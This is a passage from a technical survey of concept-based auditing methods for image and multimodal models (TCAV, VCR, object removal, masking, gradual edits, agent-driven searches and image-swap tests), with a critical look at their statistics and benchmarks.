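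However, the coloured bars probably expose a deeper problem, which lies in the vector itself. The simplest way to compute *v* is to subtract the mean activations of the images without the concept from the mean activations of those with it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this version because it is fast and stable. Suppose the part of the network after the chosen layer is linear, so that *h* = *w* · *a* for some fixed weights *w*. Then the derivative is

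$$S = w \cdot (\bar a_{\text{red}} - \bar a_{\text{green}}) = \bar h_{\text{red}} - \bar h_{\text{green}}$$

The right-hand side is the plain association between colour and the output. In this case the gradient adds no information, and the TCAV score is 1.0 whenever the association is positive, even if recolouring a bar would not change the output.

A trained linear classifier can avoid this if the layer still encodes colour clearly, because colour then separates the red bars from the green ones better than orientation does. But a network that doesn't use colour may hardly encode it in its later layers, and the classifier would have to use orientation instead. Goyal and colleagues say only that the correlation "probably" caused TCAV's error. Repeating the procedure 500 times wouldn't reveal the problem, because every run would use the same red bars, most of which are horizontal.

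Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found a similar false positive in *Explaining Explainability*. They generated images containing several small objects, each with its own colour, shape and texture, and trained networks to report whether there was a striped triangle. When colours and shapes were independent, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also scored highly. The network had recognised all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably doesn't use red. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than Goyal and colleagues' recolouring test, because a network could raise its output a little for red and still get every striped triangle right.

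The choice of layer can also change the answer. In a network that detected solid red squares, the concept "cross" had a positive influence when tested at one layer and a negative influence at another. Simple classifiers could decode shapes from every layer with over 93% accuracy, so the concept wasn't missing from either. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, which exposes such disagreements but doesn't show which layer gives the right answer.

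TCAV has done better when auditors already suspect a specific feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of training images, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To verify that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as reliant on the signal if more than 85% of its answers switched to the planted class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those specific signals, but it was less effective for the blur.

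They also asked 200 people to judge whether models were fit for use, with the help of various explanations. Participants who hadn't been told what to look for couldn't detect the shortcuts with any of the methods. Only TCAV helped those who had been told, and only with the visible signals. This makes sense because TCAV users have to supply pictures of the concept, so they must already suspect that the model relies on it.

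### Testing thousands of concepts at once

Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), the method that Janizek and colleagues developed, removes the need to suspect a concept in advance. It tests a whole vocabulary and takes its concept labels from an annotator model instead of a hand-picked set of pictures. It works as follows:

1. Use OpenCLIP to compute a concept score *y* for every probe image and every word.
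2. Give each image to the target model with the same prompt, and record the activations at one layer for the last token of the prompt. Stack them in a matrix *A* with one row per image.
3. For each concept *k*, fit a linear regression that predicts its scores from the activations, and scale the weights to length 1 to get the concept vector *v*ₖ:

$$\hat w_k = \arg\min_w \|Aw - y_k\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2 \qquad v_k = \frac{\hat w_k}{\|\hat w_k\|}$$

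4. Compute the gradient of the target's output *f*, such as the log-probability of "malignant", with respect to the activations *a*ᵢ of each image. Average its component along the concept vector over all *N* images:

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(a_i)\cdot v_k$$

5. Repeat everything on bootstrap resamples of the probe set, which are new sets of images drawn from the old one with replacement. Use a t-test to check whether the mean of ψₖ differs from zero, and divide the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of concepts (the Bonferroni correction).

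The λ term penalises large weights. Without it, the regression would have no unique solution, because there are thousands of activations and only hundreds of images. Unlike TCAV, VCR averages the derivatives themselves, so a tiny but consistent response gets a small score. With 328 images and one graphics processor, VCR took only 8 seconds longer to score 20,000 concepts than to score 500, and each run took about 60 to 90 seconds in total.

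The regression partly protects against the problem with the coloured bars. If the activations encode both colour and orientation, the regression estimates the direction that predicts colour when orientation is held fixed. This is like the statistical adjustment in the previous section, but applied to the model's activations. It also needs probe images that have one feature without the other.

But regression weights introduce an error of their own. Suppose one activation equals *c* + *e*, where *c* is the concept score and *e* is an unrelated quantity such as brightness. A second activation equals *e* and is also the model's output. Adding the concept to an image changes *c*, which doesn't affect the output. The regression recovers *c* exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), ignoring the penalty. The derivative of the output along this vector,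 scaled to unit length, is −0.71, so VCR would indicate that the concept lowers the output.

The difference-of-means vector would point along the first activation here and correctly give a derivative of zero. Difference of means therefore succeeds in this example but fails on the coloured bars, while the regression does the opposite. An auditor who doesn't know how the model encodes its features can't tell which kind of error to expect.

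### Why more replicates make the p-values smaller

If a concept's score has mean *m* and standard deviation *s* over *R* resamples, the t-test uses

$$t = \frac{m}{s/\sqrt{R}}$$

Running more resamples doesn't systematically change the mean score *m* or the standard deviation *s*, but the t-statistic *t* grows with the square root of the number of resamples *R*. Suppose the mean score is half a standard deviation above zero. With 10 resamples, *t* is 1.6 and the p-value is about 0.15. With 25 resamples the p-value is about 0.02, and with 200 it is less than one in a billion.

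The auditor hasn't looked at any new images in the meantime. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 31% of the resamples still give a negative score. The t-test shows only that the average over resamples of these images isn't zero, which is true of almost any concept. To test whether the result would hold for other images of the same kind, the auditor should compare *m* with *s* itself, because the spread over bootstrap resamples already estimates the uncertainty due to the choice of images. In this example, that gives a p-value of about 0.62, however many resamples there are.

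Even a strict significance threshold can admit concepts whose sign varies between replicates. Janizek and colleagues ran VCR on chest X-rays with about 10,000 words, using 25 random splits of the images as replicates. Bonferroni correction for the number of words lowered the threshold to 0.000005. A concept could still pass with a mean only 1.2 standard deviations from zero, in which case about one split in eight would give the opposite sign. The correction does not account for the number of replicates. Reporting the share of replicates with each sign would be more informative than the p-value.

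TCAV's t-test has the same property, and researchers disagree about how many runs it should use. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the concept vector becomes steadily more precise as the number of random images grows, but the TCAV score may not, because derivatives near zero can change sign from run to run. They recommend averaging the scores of several modest runs, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues argue that smaller runs produce noisier vectors, which pull the expected score towards 0.5. They would use all the images for one vector and replace the count of signs with a smooth function that counts a derivative near zero as about one half.

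Schnoor and colleagues seem to have the better solution, since it deals with the cause of the instability. But both papers are mainly about whether a score is reproducible, and the coloured bars show that a reproducible score can be wrong.

### A benchmark with independent features

Janizek and colleagues tested VCR on eight pairs of simple features, such as red and green rectangles or squares and circles. For each pair, they fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, a generative multimodal model, on 400 images to label images "positive" or "negative". One feature's correlation with the positive label was set to one of five values from −1 to +1, and the other feature had the opposite correlation. With ten versions of each training set and two features per model, there were 800 conditions.

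To measure what each model had learned, they used 200 new images: 50 with both features, 50 with neither, and 50 with each feature alone. Since the features were independent in these images, the difference in the model's mean output with and without a feature measures that feature's effect.

VCR's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured effects, so they account for about 28% of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but left/right and top/bottom showed no significant positive relationship. The benchmark therefore supports using VCR as a rough guide to which features matter, but not to measure how much they matter.

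The failure on positions may come from the annotator model rather than the gradients. Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for concepts such as "stripes on the left" from images that showed stripes only there, and these vectors correctly distinguished a network that detected striped triangles on the left from one that detected them on the right. VCR has no such images and relies on OpenCLIP to score position words. The two studies also used different kinds of network, so this explanation is only a guess.

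Two of the six successes are less convincing than they look. For empty versus filled shapes and for striped versus solid ones, the words Janizek and colleagues had planned to use weren't significant, so they looked at VCR's top-ranked words and used "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube" instead. These are reasonable descriptions of the shapes, but choosing words because VCR ranked them highly makes VCR more likely to appear to work. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to guess that "cube" meant a solid fill.

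Janizek and colleagues compared VCR with a plain correlation score, which correlates a concept's OpenCLIP score with the model's probability of answering "positive" across the probe images and uses no gradients or activations. The correlation score did about as well as VCR, and by their account slightly better. They attribute this to the similarity between the training data and the probe set. But the probe set was balanced no matter how skewed the training data were, so the balance is a better explanation, because two features that are independent in the probe set can't confound each other.

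The comparison also favours the correlation score because the score is calculated in nearly the same way as the measured effect it is judged against. The measured effect is the relation between the true feature labels and the model's outputs on the 200 images, while the correlation score replaces the true labels with OpenCLIP's scores for those features. Its success therefore mostly shows that OpenCLIP can recognise simple shapes and colours. The result provides little evidence of how well a correlational audit would do on ordinary photographs, where features are not independent.

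### A benchmark with a reversed correlation

In another experiment, Janizek and colleagues deliberately made the probe set misleading. They used the six pairs that didn't involve position and gave the two features in each pair different roles. The table shows how often each feature appeared in positive and negative images.

| | Feature A: positive / negative | Feature B: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
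| Training set | 100% / 0% | 10% / 90% |
| Probe set | 100% / 0% | 80% / 20% |

Feature B had a correlation of −0.8 with the positive label in training and about +0.6 in the probe set. A model that had learned to use B should therefore treat it as a sign of "negative", even though B appears mostly in positive images in the probe set. VCR gave B a negative score in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for the correlation score. Both methods gave A a positive score in at least 98% of runs. Janizek and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a smaller OpenFlamingo model and when they fine-tuned a different part of the network.

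The confounding formula explains why the correlation score did so badly. Let *a* be the effect of A on the output and *b* the effect of B. In the probe set, A appears in 80% of the images with B and 20% of those without it, so the association of B with the output is *b* + 0.6*a*. This is negative only if B lowers the output by more than 60% as much as A raises it. If B lowered the output half as much as A raised it, the association would still be positive. The experiment shows that an association can have the wrong sign, but the 18% figure doesn't estimate how often correlational audits are right in practice, which depends on how strongly the features in a probe set are correlated.

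VCR's 92% may also include false alarms. According to the paper's appendix, a run counted as correct if the score for B was negative, the direction designed into the training data. But A predicted the training labels perfectly, so a model could have learned the task without using B. The appendix says that the model should learn to "ignore or inversely weight" B. If a model ignored B, the correct score was zero, so a negative score was a false alarm.

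This is a realistic possibility, because the 10/90 split matches the coloured-bars experiment, where the network did ignore colour. But that network had plenty of training data, whereas these models saw 400 images each and may well have learned to use both features. The result is also hard to explain if none of them used B. Random scores would have been negative in about half of the runs, and any mixing of A into the vector for B would have made the scores positive, since the two features tended to occur together in the probe set. So VCR probably detected a real negative response in many of the 55 successful runs. Janizek and colleagues also measured the actual effects. Scoring the signs against those effects, with "no effect" as a possible answer, would have shown how many of the 55 runs detected a real response.

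The 18% also applies only to the correlation score. Janizek and colleagues describe that score as similar to MA-MONET, but they didn't run MA-MONET. MA-MONET starts from the model's errors, whereas the correlation score uses the model's outputs on all the images. In the shifted probe set, a model that relied only on A would make almost no errors, so MA-MONET might have returned nothing. A model that used B would err mostly on positive images with B and negative images without it, so MA-MONET might have correctly identified B.

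In both benchmarks, Janizek and colleagues checked VCR's scores for the planted features, but not how many unrelated words among the thousands in its vocabulary passed the significance test. As with MA-MONET's own benchmark, the most useful addition would be a planted feature that the model has been shown not to use.

### What gradients add, and what they require

Gradients can show how a model would respond to changes that never occur in the probe set. A method like VCR can therefore, in principle, detect that a feature lowers the output even when the feature appears mostly in images with high outputs. The shifted benchmark is fairly good evidence that this sometimes works.

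But the gradient describes a very small change in the activations along a direction the auditor estimated. Adding a real object to an image changes the activations more and may move them in a different direction. The annotator's word may also be the wrong name for the direction. Janizek and colleagues therefore call VCR a "hypothesis-generation tool", and they followed up its findings on skin images by editing the images.

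VCR also needs the target model's activations and gradients, so it can't run with query-only access. Janizek and colleagues wanted to explain a behaviour that other researchers had observed in commercial models, but had to study an open model that behaved similarly. Their findings might not apply to the commercial models.

By contrast, the tests that established the right answers in these experiments, such as recolouring a bar or adding a tag to an X-ray, require only querying the model.

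## What interventions can an auditor make with queries alone?

Query-only access hides a model's gradients, but the auditor still chooses the input, so a black-box audit doesn't have to be correlational. The auditor can compare the target's outputs for an image *x* and an edited copy *x̃*:

$$\Delta = f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$$

If only the concept differs, the mean of Δ over many images estimates the causal concept effect.

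When an interface returns only text, the auditor can send each version many times and use the share of replies that say "malignant" as *f*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 on a single image, the auditor needs about 400 replies per version. Sending 400 different pairs of images once each takes the same number of queries and gives a result that applies to more than one image, but it can't show which images the effect comes from.

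### Ways to change an image

Every kind of edit holds some things fixed and disturbs others.

| Change | What stays fixed | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Render a synthetic scene | Everything the auditor scripts, such as lighting and camera | The whole image may look unlike the photographs the model usually receives |
| Move something and photograph it again | The object, the camera and the background | Shadows, and which parts of the object are visible |
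| Paste in an object from another image | All pixels outside the pasted area | The object may hide something, and its edges, scale or lighting may not match |
| Mask a region | All pixels outside the region | Everything else in the region disappears, and the mask itself is visible |
| Remove an object and fill the gap | Most pixels outside the region | The filling model has to invent a background |
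| Edit with a generative model | Whatever the editing model preserves | Possibly any pixel |

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, tested CLIP's response to orientation by photographing a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. At each angle, they computed the cosine similarity between the photograph and ten descriptions of each animal. For the stegosaurus, the similarity to the correct descriptions was highest when the toy stood sideways and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera.

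The conference version, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), adds a rendered frog, rotated around three axes with one image per degree. CLIP's similarity scores fell most when the frog was upside down. Orientation also changed the scores for the real toys, but CLIP still matched every photograph to the right animal. Turning a toy also changes which parts of it are visible. The giraffe scored highest with its head in profile, so the visible shape of the head may matter more than the angle.

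Some skin-image collections contain colourful patches that occur mostly with harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler also pasted such patches into ten melanoma images and tested four kinds of network. Networks trained on data where half the moles had patches responded at least eight times as strongly as the same networks trained without patches. The second group's weak response shows that covering part of the image with a foreign object had little effect in itself.

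### Removing objects and hiding regions

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automate the removal of objects:

1. A multimodal language model, Gemma 3, lists the concepts it finds in an image. It has no fixed vocabulary.
2. A segmentation model, SAM3, outlines each concept. OCCAM drops any concept that SAM3 can't outline.
3. An inpainting model, LaMa, erases one outlined region at a time and fills the gap to match the surroundings.
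4. The target model classifies each edited image. A concept's contribution is the fall in the score of the class that the target chose for the original image.

OCCAM needs only the target's class scores. On 15,380 images and three classifiers, removing the most influential concept in an image lowered the target's confidence by 94% to 96% on average. Removing regions chosen by CE-FAM, which needs the target's activations, lowered it by 84% to 88%. Russo and colleagues take the larger drops as evidence that OCCAM finds what matters to the decision. But erasing a larger region will usually lower confidence more, and this comparison doesn't adjust for size. OCCAM's concepts for a macaw include "macaw" and "parrot", and removing either one removes the bird, so the auditor learns very little if the classifier then stops predicting "macaw".

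They also removed each model's three most influential concepts from the images it had to classify, this time with an adjustment for size.

| Target model | No removal | One concept | Two concepts | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| SigLIP | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Russo and colleagues suggest that SigLIP relies on more of the image than the CLIP models do, but the evidence is thin. After one removal, SigLIP kept 37% of its original accuracy and the CLIP models kept 33% to 35%. Each model's images also had a different set of concepts removed, so the models weren't classifying the same edited images.

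For volleyball pictures, the influential concepts included "smiling faces" and, for SigLIP, "youth". No segmentation model can outline youth separately from a young person, so removing "youth" presumably removed players. The auditor has tested the erased region, whatever name the language model gave it.

The same problem affects Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, whose method covers regions instead of erasing objects. For a concept such as "smiling", it works as follows:

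1. Use SigLIP to find the 50 images in a collection that best match the concept.
2. Divide each image into square patches, and select those whose similarity to the concept is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. This is usually about 7% of the patches.
3. Cover the selected patches in seven different ways, including blur, solid black, solid white, noise and a shift to the opposite hue.
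4. Keep the version in which the change to SigLIP's image vector points most nearly in the concept's direction.
5. Subtract the target's output for the covered image from its output for the original. Average the differences over the images, then divide by their standard deviation.

Masking the mouth hides a smile, but also lipstick and moustaches. The output of a classifier that distinguishes men from women could therefore change a lot when the mouth is masked, even if the classifier doesn't rely on smiles. Masking works better for a concept that has its own outline, and it can't test lighting, as Tokas and colleagues acknowledge.

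A tie has an outline, so an auditor can cover it in an image. In a test of ten image-captioning models, Tokas and colleagues subtracted the total probability of words such as "she" from that of words such as "he" in each caption. Covering ties made the captions less male by this measure in nine models, and covering cakes made them less female in seven. The method requires word probabilities, which not every interface returns.

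To check the method, Tokas and colleagues compared its ranking of concepts with a reference ranking. The rank correlation was 0.42 to 0.62 on celebrity faces, where TCAV reached at most 0.32, and 0.26 to 0.34 on everyday scenes, where TCAV reached at most 0.12. However, they made the reference ranking by covering regions in black, so the comparison favours any method that covers regions.

A further experiment avoids this circularity. Tokas and colleagues added a coloured block, one colour per class, to a share of the training images ranging from 0% to 100%, and trained a separate classifier at each level. As the classifiers came to depend on the block, covering real concepts affected them less. The average effect correlated with their accuracy on images without the block, at 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. This is good evidence that the scores reflect the model and not only the images.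 The experiment doesn't test whether the method ranks "smiling" and "bald" in the right order, because it averages over all the concepts.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates another weakness in the ranking. A concept that lowers the output by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, scores 2, while one that lowers it by 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.30, scores 1. Tokas and colleagues advise users to read a higher rank as stronger reliance, but here the concept with one thirtieth of the effect ranks first. The averages alone would better indicate how much each concept matters.

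### Why removal can miss a feature

Hiding a feature doesn't always stop a model from responding to it, because the rest of the image may give it away. Let *f*₁ be the output when the concept is visible and *f*₀ the output when something else is visible in its place. Suppose that, when the region is hidden, the model behaves as if the concept were there with probability *q*, judging by what remains. Its output is then *qf*₁ + (1 − *q*)*f*₀, and the measured effect of hiding the concept is

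$$f_1 - [q f_1 + (1-q) f_0] = (1-q)(f_1 - f_0)$$

If the true difference is 0.8 and the surroundings make the concept 95% likely, removing the concept would show an effect of only 0.04, while replacing it with a visible alternative would show the full 0.8. Real models may not follow this formula, but it illustrates how a very important feature could seem irrelevant.

Tokas and colleagues report what may be a case of this. They tested PRUE, a model that finds crop fields from two satellite images of the same place, one from the planting season and one from harvest. Covering land with complex cultivation patterns in either image alone hardly changed PRUE's output, but covering it in both changed the output substantially. They conclude that PRUE has learned that such land looks different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that one uncovered image gives PRUE enough information. Either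 way, an auditor who had covered only one image would have wrongly concluded that the concept didn't affect PRUE's output.

OCCAM's treatment of macaws runs the same risk. OCCAM stores its results in a database, which a language model uses to write a summary for each class. The macaw summary reports that removing the beak or the eye had little effect, and suggests that the classifier doesn't mainly use them. But a macaw without a beak still has its eye and plumage, so a classifier that uses all three may still recognize the bird in that picture.

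Replacing a feature gives the model evidence against it instead of only removing evidence for it. For example, the third leg on the ostrich in the first section contradicts the usual count of two, while a hidden leg would still be consistent with it. The hue shift in Hide and Seek is also a replacement, since it changes a region's colour but keeps its texture and edges.

The result of replacing an object in an image depends on what replaces it. In one driving scene from *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), an image editor turned a grey car in an intersection into a red bicycle held upright by a person. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the missing car, the bicycle or the person. Changing the grey car into a red one would test colour much more cleanly, and a second replacement colour would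 show whether the effect was specific to red.

### Changing several features at once

Even a perfect replacement can fail to show reliance if another feature is enough to produce the same answer. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bench detector that responds to wooden benches and beaches. Suppose the detector outputs 0.9 when its condition holds and 0.1 otherwise.

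| Image | Needs wood AND beach | Needs wood OR beach |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden bench on a beach | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Metal bench on a beach | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wooden bench in a street | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Metal bench in a street | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An auditor who starts with a wooden bench on a beach and changes one feature at a time will find that both features appear to affect the AND detector and neither appears to affect the OR detector. Starting with a metal bench in a street gives the opposite result, because adding either feature is enough to trigger the OR detector but not the AND detector. Edits in both directions are therefore useful, as are edits that change both features together.

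Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, give formal definitions for such cases:

- An **abductive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when every other concept is erased.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

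"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would also work. For a wooden bench on a beach, the AND detector has one abductive explanation, {wood, beach}, and two contrastive explanations, {wood} and {beach}. The OR detector has two abductive explanations, {wood} and {beach}, and one contrastive explanation, {wood, beach}.

The number of possible sets doubles with each added concept, so 300 concepts give 2³⁰⁰ sets. To make the search feasible, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original prediction. Under this assumption, they can test a set with one run of the model's final part. They also cap the size of the sets or the number of search steps.

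An auditor with queries alone cannot use CLIP to erase concepts from a target model's internal vectors. This method maps the target's vector for an image into CLIP's vector space, erases the concepts there, maps the result back and runs the rest of the target on it. The auditor must be able to read the original vector and insert the new one.

It also produces many explanations. One search and erasure method produced an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image for a network that had correctly recognised cars. Canizales and colleagues found that ten or fewer were usually enough to cover all the images being explained, and that short explanations covered the most images. Some of these widely shared explanations are bizarre. For satellite photographs that CLIP correctly labelled as annual crops, they include "fairy" alone and "coal" alone.

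Irrelevant concepts seem more likely to be misnamed than to show that a model relies on the wrong things, which Canizales and colleagues consider possible. One of their erasure methods leaves intact the part of the vector that the vocabulary doesn't describe. That part may account for most of the support for a prediction, with the direction named "fairy" adding only a little.

The definitions don't depend on internal vectors, so an auditor with query-only access can apply them to edited images if there are few features. Testing every combination of four features, each in two versions, means making and checking 16 images, and ten features would need 1,024. A sensible compromise is to test every feature alone and then every pair, which takes 55 edited versions for ten features.

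### Changing a feature by degrees

Comparing two versions also doesn't show what happens between them. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier that may shift towards "old" as someone's hair turns from brown to grey, but may return to "young" when it becomes platinum white, a colour some young people choose. Comparing only brown with white would then show no effect.

They make a series of images with an editing model that follows text instructions. These editors have a setting, the guidance scale, that controls how closely the result follows the instruction. Raising it step by step gives a gradual change. If *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ are the target's outputs for the series, Penzel and Denzler's score is approximately the mean absolute change per step:

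$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |f_{i+1} - f_i|$$

An auditor can compute the score from the model's outputs alone. For an edit with two versions, it is the absolute difference between their outputs. The score has no sign, so a feature that raises the output and one that lowers it can have the same score, and the auditor has to look at the curve to tell them apart.

Penzel and Denzler tested the method on classifiers of cats and dogs. They trained one on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The dark-cat classifier was 94% accurate on test images with the same colours and 46% accurate with the colours reversed, so it had learned to use fur colour. When they gradually blackened the fur of a light dog, the predictions of the two biased classifiers changed, while those of the classifier trained on ordinary photographs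 didn't.

The scores separated the classifiers less well, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. The ordinary classifier's output had also moved towards "cat" but had not crossed the threshold. Averages over many images separate the classifiers much better. In the conference version, darkening light cats gave a score of 0.0010 for the ordinary classifier and 0.0025 and 0.0041 for the biased ones.

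To rule out random variation, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the original score is unusual. This tests whether the outputs follow the order of the images. A network usually responds smoothly to a smooth change, so almost any edit is likely to pass. All six results for the single dog were significant, including one where changing the background moved a classifier's output by an average of 0.00006 per step. Significance is therefore a poor reason to call a feature important, and effect size is a better one.

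Penzel and Denzler's method also shows how an edit's effect differs between images. They trained eight kinds of network to tell young faces from old ones. Greying the hair in one young person's photograph sometimes changed the networks' answers. According to the conference version, the same edit to a second person's photograph had almost no effect on any of the networks, perhaps because visible makeup was a stronger sign of youth. For the first person, one network's sensitivity to grey hair also rose and fell sharply during training, even though it classified the unedited photograph correctly throughout. An auditor should therefore repeat the test after a model update, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

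### Letting an agent choose the edits

All these tests require a candidate feature. Li and colleagues automate the search for one with SAIA, an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a target model and something it recognises, such as a teacher, the agent works in rounds:

1. It looks at the images in a collection that get the highest scores from the target, and proposes an attribute that might explain them.
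2. It generates new images or edits existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and records the target's scores.
3. It revises its hypothesis until it reaches a conclusion.
4. A separate language model writes descriptions of images with and without the attribute. An image generator draws them, and the target scores them.
5. If the two sets of scores are too similar, the agent studies the exceptions and starts another round.

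Li and colleagues' agent needs only a score for each image. In one run, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. It changed this hypothesis because some pictures in such settings scored poorly and the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with. The agent can run for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

SAIA was evaluated on 130 models, each built to rely on a known attribute. The benchmark covers 18 types of reliance, including colour, material, background and the age or gender of people in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute. For example, when the detector finds a bird, the combined model returns the full score if the checker also finds a beach and a lower score if it doesn't. The right answer is known by design, although "beach" means whatever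 the checker classifies as a beach.

SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' responses better with each round, but less well for unusual attributes, as with an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's expectations may have limited what it looked for. A language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler methods and judged which was closer to the truth. When the built-in reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest improvement over the 50% that would mean no preference.

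Ten further models relied on two attributes each, like the bench detectors above. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five AND models and one of the five OR models, which is too few models to estimate success rates precisely. A version of the agent without steps 4 and 5 never found both. Li and colleagues think SAIA did badly on OR models because it stops once it has found one attribute. Another obstacle may be that removing one attribute from an image with both leaves the score unchanged, as in the bench table.

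SAIA also found that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds. Li and colleagues' evidence is that pictures of teachers in classrooms scored higher than pictures of teachers elsewhere. But the two sets of images were generated separately, and the instructions deliberately let everything except the attribute vary. An image generator may add a blackboard, books, pupils and a pointing arm when asked for a teacher in a classroom, but draw someone who could have any job when asked for a teacher in a park.

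The comparison shows the effect of adding "classroom" to the description, including everything the generator changes in response. CLIP may well rely on the room, but the test can't distinguish the effect of the room from that of the blackboard or the pose. Placing the same teacher in front of different backgrounds would be more convincing, and SAIA already has an editing tool that could do this.

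### Testing the reasons a model gives

A generative multimodal model offers another source of candidates, because the auditor can ask it to explain its answer. Ding and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. Ask the target a question about an image, and then ask for an explanation.
2. Have a language model extract the visual features that the explanation cites.
3. Have an image editor change one of these features, and check automatically that the change is mostly in the right place.
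4. Ask the target the question again, with the edited image.
5. Have a language model judge whether the new answer fits the edited image, and whether the new explanation still cites evidence that is gone. The target passes only if it does well on both.

In one example, the target identified a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the target gave the same answer and cited the strings again.

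An unchanged answer isn't always a failure. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still recognise the car without headlights. Ding and colleagues count this as a pass if the new explanation stops mentioning the headlights. This rule is sensible, but the score doesn't measure reliance, because a model could pass by correctly describing a feature that had no influence on its answer.

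On 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of six models, passing 60% of the tests. The others passed 44% to 57%. All six did worst on the spatial questions, passing 22% to 43%. The models' answers fitted the edited images more often than their explanations did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash after the first edit, 71% of answers fitted, compared with 61% of explanations. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

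These figures depend somewhat on the judge. Two people checked a sample of the judgements, and the language model agreed with them in 83 of the 88 cases where they agreed with each other. But using GPT-5.2 instead of a Qwen model to extract the features and judge the replies lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate from 60% to 54%.

A failure can also have more than one cause. The model may not have used the strings, or it may have used them but did not detect that they were gone. Asking "Does this racket have strings?" about the edited image would help distinguish these cases. Ding and colleagues say that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

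For an auditor looking for shortcuts, the main drawback is that the test edits only features named in the model's explanations. A skin-lesion model might rely on ink markings while its explanations cite only the lesion's irregular border. The editor would then keep changing the border and leave the ink unchanged. The auditor would need another source, such as a concept-association audit, for the idea of testing ink.

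## Which controls does an intervention need?

Editing an image rarely changes only one thing. If an auditor erases the hospital's marker from a chest X-ray and the probability of "pneumonia" falls, the model may have been relying on the marker. But the editing software may also have blurred the corner, or shifted the contrast of the whole picture. The measured change is a sum:

$$\text{measured change} = \text{effect of the concept} + \text{effect of everything else the edit changed}$$

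A control is a further comparison or check that estimates the second term or keeps it small. The need for controls is clearest in an audit that replaced the whole image, the largest possible edit.

### Swapping whole X-rays

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems with downloadable weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five were generative multimodal models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a vision-only reference, a simple classifier that received the image without the question.

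For the 1,852 questions that ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present, they kept the question and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. One swap used an X-ray with the same label for the finding, so the right answer stayed the same. The other used an X-ray with the opposite label, so the right answer changed. They then took the questions that a system had originally answered correctly and computed three percentages:

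- **UAR** (unrelated-image answer rate): the share of correct answers that stay the same under the same-label swap.
- **OFR** (opposite-label flip rate): the share of correct answers that change under the opposite-label swap.
- **SSP** (swap specificity premium): OFR − (100 − UAR), or how much more often answers change when the label changes than when it doesn't.

| System | Changed, opposite label (OFR) | Changed, same label (100 − UAR) | SSP (95% interval) |
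|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | 59.5 | 17.7 | 41.8 (38.8 to 44.8) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 (27.8 to 34.1) |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 | 29.6 (26.6 to 32.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 22.7 (19.7 to 25.8) |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 | 1.4 (−1.0 to 3.9) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(Gemma's SSP differs slightly from the difference between its two rates because it covers only the questions that Gemma answered with all three X-rays.)

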